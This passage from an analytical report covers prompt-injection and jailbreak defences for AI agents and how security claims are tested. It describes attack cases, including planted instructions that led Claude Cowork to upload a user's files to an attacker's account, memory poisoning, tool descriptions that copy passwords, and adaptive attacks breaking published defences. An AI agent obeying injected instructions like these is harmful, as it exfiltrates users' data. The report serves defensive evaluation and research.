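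FlowSeal labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the agent recognises a privacy question. It reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. A model that doesn't see the attacker's conversation still has to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. FlowSeal also relies on some other defence to deal with prompt injection, so these results don't cover an agent that an injection has taken over.

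### Memory and compressed conversations

Labels can also disappear between sessions. In a third example from Cai and colleagues, an agent reads a document containing a revenue forecast and saves the forecast as a note. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent includes the forecast. The FIDES baseline had access only to the second session, where the note looked like the agent's own. In memory poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting a false fact or an instruction in the agent's stored notes and waiting for the agent to use it in a later session. Under the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time, a stranger's text that comes back as a saved note doesn't count as untrusted input unless the builder treats memory as untrusted.

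The obvious remedy is to save the label with the note. An agent that reads a lot of outside text will then collect many notes labeled untrusted, and under a FIDES policy each one it consults will restrict what it can do in that session.

Long conversations create a similar problem within one session. When a conversation nears the model's text limit, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that the software inserted every one as a message from the user.

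This matters for tools such as Progent, which set an agent's permissions based on the user's latest message. In one test, the user had named an account for the rent, but a notice the agent read gave an attacker's account as plain data. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent used a summary by a leading model, its new policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The policy never permitted this when Progent used the user's own words. The summarising models usually flagged injected instructions but not false data, as expected from the limit on text-only systems.

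Progent normally writes one policy for a whole session, but Fei's team changed it to write a new one for each request. A fixed policy would have avoided the problem, but with it the agent finished only 12% of the user's later tasks, compared with 68% with per-request policies.

In their repair, the agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only what the user typed. The software authenticates each user message with a cryptographic code on arrival and copies it unchanged when compressing the conversation. It also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, because authentication alone wouldn't detect an attacker who kept "Pay Anna" and dropped a later "Cancel that". If any check fails, the agent isn't allowed to act, so an attacker can block the agent but can't change its permissions. No attack succeeded in tests on 40 attacked tasks or with eight attacks designed for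 this defence. Text that the user pastes in still counts as the user's own, and an amount that the user leaves to a document is as uncertain as before.

### Rules that stop fitting their surroundings

Information-flow control depends on a list of trusted locations, whose ownership can change. In 2025 the security company Noma found that Salesforce's agent could load images from an expired domain that was still on its trusted list. Noma's researchers registered the domain and received customers' data in their server logs, much as Carlini's team had taken over expired addresses in image datasets.

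Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, blocked outbound traffic except to a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor planted an instruction containing its own Anthropic account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to PromptArmor's account. The attack did not require taking over an allowed domain, because the list permitted traffic to any customer's account at Anthropic.

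Checking a tool before installing it isn't enough either. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool whose code only sends whatever text the model writes. A harmless version comes with instructions for the model to use a fixed template, and a malicious one comes with instructions to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code must reach the same verdict on both. The paper proves that such a reviewer, if sound, can never exempt the tool from checks during use.

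PACE therefore checks each action immediately before it happens, when its exact content and recipient are known. It compares the action with permissions drawn from the user's request and searches the outgoing text for secrets, including copies in several standard encodings. This search doesn't cover paraphrases or translations. In 79 comparisons with other defences across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents using PACE had task completion rates at most three percentage points below those of unprotected agents. But the proofs don't cover the tested version, because it can restore an action that one check has blocked, or repair an action without rechecking the result.

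### What mainstream products use

Large companies have put parts of these designs into products. Safe Url and Claude's rules for fetching pages both restrict a sink. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering personal and small-business accounts a stronger option, Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI says injections can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison praised the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably prevent data theft. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode was meant for people at higher risk and made the product less useful.

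Unlike CaMeL, none of these measures keeps untrusted text away from the planner. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES with a tutorial, so developers can build on it, but that isn't evidence that any widely used assistant has adopted it.

Anthropic has chosen to rely more on a model's judgement for its coding agent. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, had tried 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, they are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack than 720 different scenarios would be. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and suggested an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a software package's instructions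 tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, which is a normal request, but the program that downloads them steals the user's data.

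## How a claim of security is tested

Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on auto mode are typical of the evidence for a defence that has not been proven secure. Testers attack the system, the attacks fail, and the developer publishes a low success rate. The value of that rate as evidence depends mostly on which attacks the testers left out.

Let A be the set of attacks that a threat model allows. Security depends on the highest success rate of any attack in A. Testers can try only some of these attacks, a smaller set T. A proof, if there is one, gives a number U that no attack in A can exceed. So

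best success rate in T ≤ best success rate in A ≤ U.

Testing gives a lower bound on what an attacker can do, and a guarantee gives an upper bound. A successful attack raises the lower bound, but if every attack fails, it stays at zero, where it was before the test. Steinhardt and colleagues had both bounds for their poisoned digits, one from the attacks they tried and one from their certificate. Randomised smoothing also provides an upper bound. Most defences for language models have no such guarantee, so their upper bound is 100%.

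### The record of broken defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven appeared strong because a side effect made the standard attacks fail, although the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and his co-authors used adaptive attacks to break six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. They found nothing to contradict the claims made for adversarial training, which did not depend on the side effect.

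The study listed five warning signs of this flaw and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. But other researchers began to treat a defence with none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still have the flaw.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave designers stricter advice, asking them to show that every attack that might work fails. It called tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Many designers then tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated,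 but a tool described in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of it. The tool found clearly stronger attacks than the best standard tool for ten of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest.

The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) retested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (a user's own attempts to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

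Three of the twelve were prompt-injection defences described earlier. The attack success rate against spotlighting rose from about 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. The PromptGuard detector let more than 90% of attacks through, and the Berkeley team's structured queries failed in every case tested. The structured queries failed because the network did not follow the boundary markers as it had been trained to, not because the markers themselves failed.

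These rates can't be compared with each other, because the team tested each defence on the tasks its designers had used. A broken defence may still be worth keeping, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The team has interests of its own, since its members include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and five of the fourteen had helped to design CaMeL, a rival approach. Two work for HackAPrompt, which runs attack competitions, and the team found that people still beat automated attacks. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

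The record is also not a random sample, because researchers choose which defences to attack and a paper about a defence that survived is harder to publish. The 2018 study is the least affected by this because it covered nearly every defence of its kind at one conference.

Carlini worked on the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he counts over nine thousand papers in ten years and "very limited progress" on one small problem. He demonstrates a defence from a top security conference whose accuracy under attack fell from 92% to 5% after he changed one character in its designers' test code. The best defences improved steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off.

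Carlini expects language models to be harder to test than image models. He says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so an automated attack has nothing precise to maximise. Defending a language model may still turn out to be easier, because text gives an attacker fewer possibilities than a picture with a million adjustable values.

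His main advice is to choose problems that can be solved without solving adversarial examples. CaMeL and FIDES fit this advice, since their guarantees hold even if the model is fooled. He also argues that people who worry only about accidents should care about attackers, because a failure that a determined adversary can't cause won't happen by chance. This is true of the best possible adversary, but much less certain of the one a developer actually hires.

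### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. A developer could truthfully describe the same system as resisting 99% of attacks or as failing against most attackers who try a hundred times.

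Attempts often aren't independent, and the single-attempt rate doesn't show how much they depend on each other. The three systems below all have a single-attempt rate of 1%.

| Attempts per target | Every target falls 1% of the time | A tenth of targets fall 10% of the time, the rest never | One target in a hundred always falls, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
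| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

The formula gives the highest possible value for an attacker who picks targets at random and learns nothing from failure. Anthropic's injection rates fell below that value. An attacker who learns from each refusal, or who knows which targets are weak, can exceed it. In the last column, an attacker who knows which targets are weak needs only one attempt.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when models look unsafe, compared single messages with longer conversations in which the attacker keeps pressing. Each message in a conversation can build on the last answer, so the messages are not independent attempts. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.19–3.64% to 11.16–16.20% for Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as the Claude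 models on single messages but does clearly worse in conversations, so the choice of test can change how models rank.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends publishing both rates and reviewing any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro would need a review. No Claude model would, because the report's figures imply a gap of at most 14 points for any of them.

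The number of targets matters too. An attacker who sends one message to each of a million users and succeeds 1% of the time gets about 10,000 victims.

### What no successes can prove

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, which for large *n* is approximately

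*p* ≤ 3/*n*.

If 300 test attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 1%, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

They also have to account for attempts that may not be independent. The 720 attacks on auto mode give a bound of 0.4% if all of them were independent. But the attacks covered only 72 scenarios, and if every attempt within a scenario was certain to have the same result, the test amounts to 72 trials and the bound is about 4%.

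This upper bound is much weaker than U, because it applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones tried. A larger sample doesn't help, as with the test of the CV-sorting model. Even 300,000 failed attacks from a public collection are no evidence that the defence would stop an attack that someone writes next week after reading how it works. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero rates on public collections were often among the easiest to break. In their view, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

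### Choosing the attacker

Testers have to choose a threat model, which sets what the attacker knows, which sources the attacker can write to, how many attempts are allowed and how much the attacker can spend. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits of those tests.

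Security engineers usually follow the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The attacker may know the design and the parameters, but not the secret key or the random numbers that the defender draws each time. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker with this much knowledge where possible. A weaker attacker might see only the model's answers, perhaps with a confidence score for each.

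Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret helped only a little when Nasr and colleagues retested it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it.

The system's trust boundary determines which sources an attacker can use. A test in which a person types harmful requests into a chat window provides no evidence that a mail assistant is secure against attacks through the emails, web pages and shared documents it reads.

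Limits on attempts are easy to overstate. A provider can close an account after ten suspicious requests, but the number of attempts in the threat model should also include those an attacker can make in private, on other accounts.

The cost of an attack connects the other choices. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker spends *c*/*p* on average for each success. At ten cents an attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, that is $100. The defence will deter someone who expects to steal $50 but not someone who expects to steal $5,000. If an attack is reusable, the attacker pays for the search only once. A $14,000 search costs $1.40 per victim if the resulting attack works on 10,000 people.

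### The dispute over realistic attackers

Some researchers object that the attackers in published papers hardly resemble real ones, including Gilmer and colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and Apruzzese and colleagues in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). The typical research attacker knows every parameter of a network and may change each pixel only by an invisible amount, but someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock the sign over. On this view, a defence against the research attacker may reduce accuracy and take computing time without stopping any real attacker. Carlini concedes part of the point, saying that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, as a famous adversarial example did, and that his field may have set itself too hard a problem.

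An unrealistic test can also make a defence look better than it is. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when they also came from Google's store. One of the features it relied on most to recognise a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. It had therefore partly learned to tell the stores apart, which an attacker could exploit without computing anything.

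The reply to Gilmer and Apruzzese is that attackers avoid difficult attacks only while those attacks aren't worth the effort. A defence built for today's crude attacks will fail when the system it protects controls more money, or when someone publishes a tool that makes a difficult attack easy. Stern and colleagues thought attackers would not profit from poisoning a spam filter, but the Berkeley team later thought of an attacker who wanted mail blocked. Nasr and colleagues therefore give their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence works at all, and they don't count it as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

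For language models, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The most effective attacks are mostly plausible English, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks still unreliable. The strongest known attacker is a patient person using a chat window, which is also a realistic threat. Most injections found on the web are crude, which supports the sceptics' view of what attackers do at present. This is a good reason to fix the easily exploited weaknesses first, but a poor basis for calling a system secure, because attackers can change their methods faster than the developer can rebuild the system.

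### The price of a jailbreak

Attacker cost offers a compromise, since it measures how strong an attacker has to be. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques on each model, then 500 combinations that an experienced tester had chosen.

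| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to have been caused by the method. Conditions varied slightly between models, but that doesn't explain the gap. The two strongest models did less reasoning in the first round, which, according to FAR.AI, should have made them easier to break.

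The dollar figures are much less reliable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully, and $954 for one who doesn't. The $24 figure is apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, although an attacker needs only one and many of them are near-copies. The models rank in the same order whichever method is used.

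The researchers calculated the $14,000 floor from a test of 1,000 combinations, none of which succeeded. That result means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in 1,000 work, and they converted this rate into money. The floor therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model. Testing 10,000 combinations without a success would raise it roughly tenfold, even if the model stayed the same. Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models overall, has the same floor for biological weapons, where the test found no universal jailbreak.

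The biology results also call for caution because the automated judge that decided which answers were harmful, built on an OpenAI model, missed many real jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found it had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If it always missed a third, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the same method found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyberattacks, where the judge missed 11%.

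The main omission is adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them all out because they cost too much to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test can therefore show that a model is weak, but passing it doesn't show that a model is secure, since the twelve defences of 2025 also passed this kind of test. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test also used plain chat, so it provides no evidence about injections into agents.

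FAR.AI is a non-profit organisation that tests models and promotes its own minimum standard, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. Its funders include a safety fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Its co-founder Adam Gleave had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, so he was not an obvious person to report that two models had withstood attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the result to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which they say have proved much more robust than earlier versions, though still imperfect.

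### What a credible claim states

A reader can judge a claim of security only if it includes the following:

- the policy, in terms specific enough that two people would agree on whether an attack had broken it;
- the attacker's knowledge, the sources the attacker can write to, the number of attempts and the budget;
- the exact version of the system, with the safeguards that were switched on;
- whether the claim rests on a proof or on tests, and for a proof, what it assumes;
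- for tests, who designed the attacks, whether they knew the defence and could adapt to it, and how long they worked;
- the success rate for one attempt and for many, with the number of independent trials and a margin of error;
- how the testers decided what counted as a success, and how often that judgement was wrong;
- what the defence costs in ordinary use, such as unfinished tasks and false alarms;
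- who paid for the work and what they stand to gain;
- the date, and the changes that would make a new test necessary.

For an imaginary mail assistant, the core of such a claim might read:

In September 2026, three testers paid by the developer spent two weeks attacking version 4.2 of the assistant with all its safeguards on. They knew the full design, could send the assistant any email and could revise their attacks after each failure. None of their 3,000 independent attacks made the assistant send mail to an address the user had not approved. For attacks like these, the success rate is below 0.1% per message with 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of a hundred messages succeeds could still be almost 10%. The testers did not try attacks through web pages, calendar invitations or saved notes.
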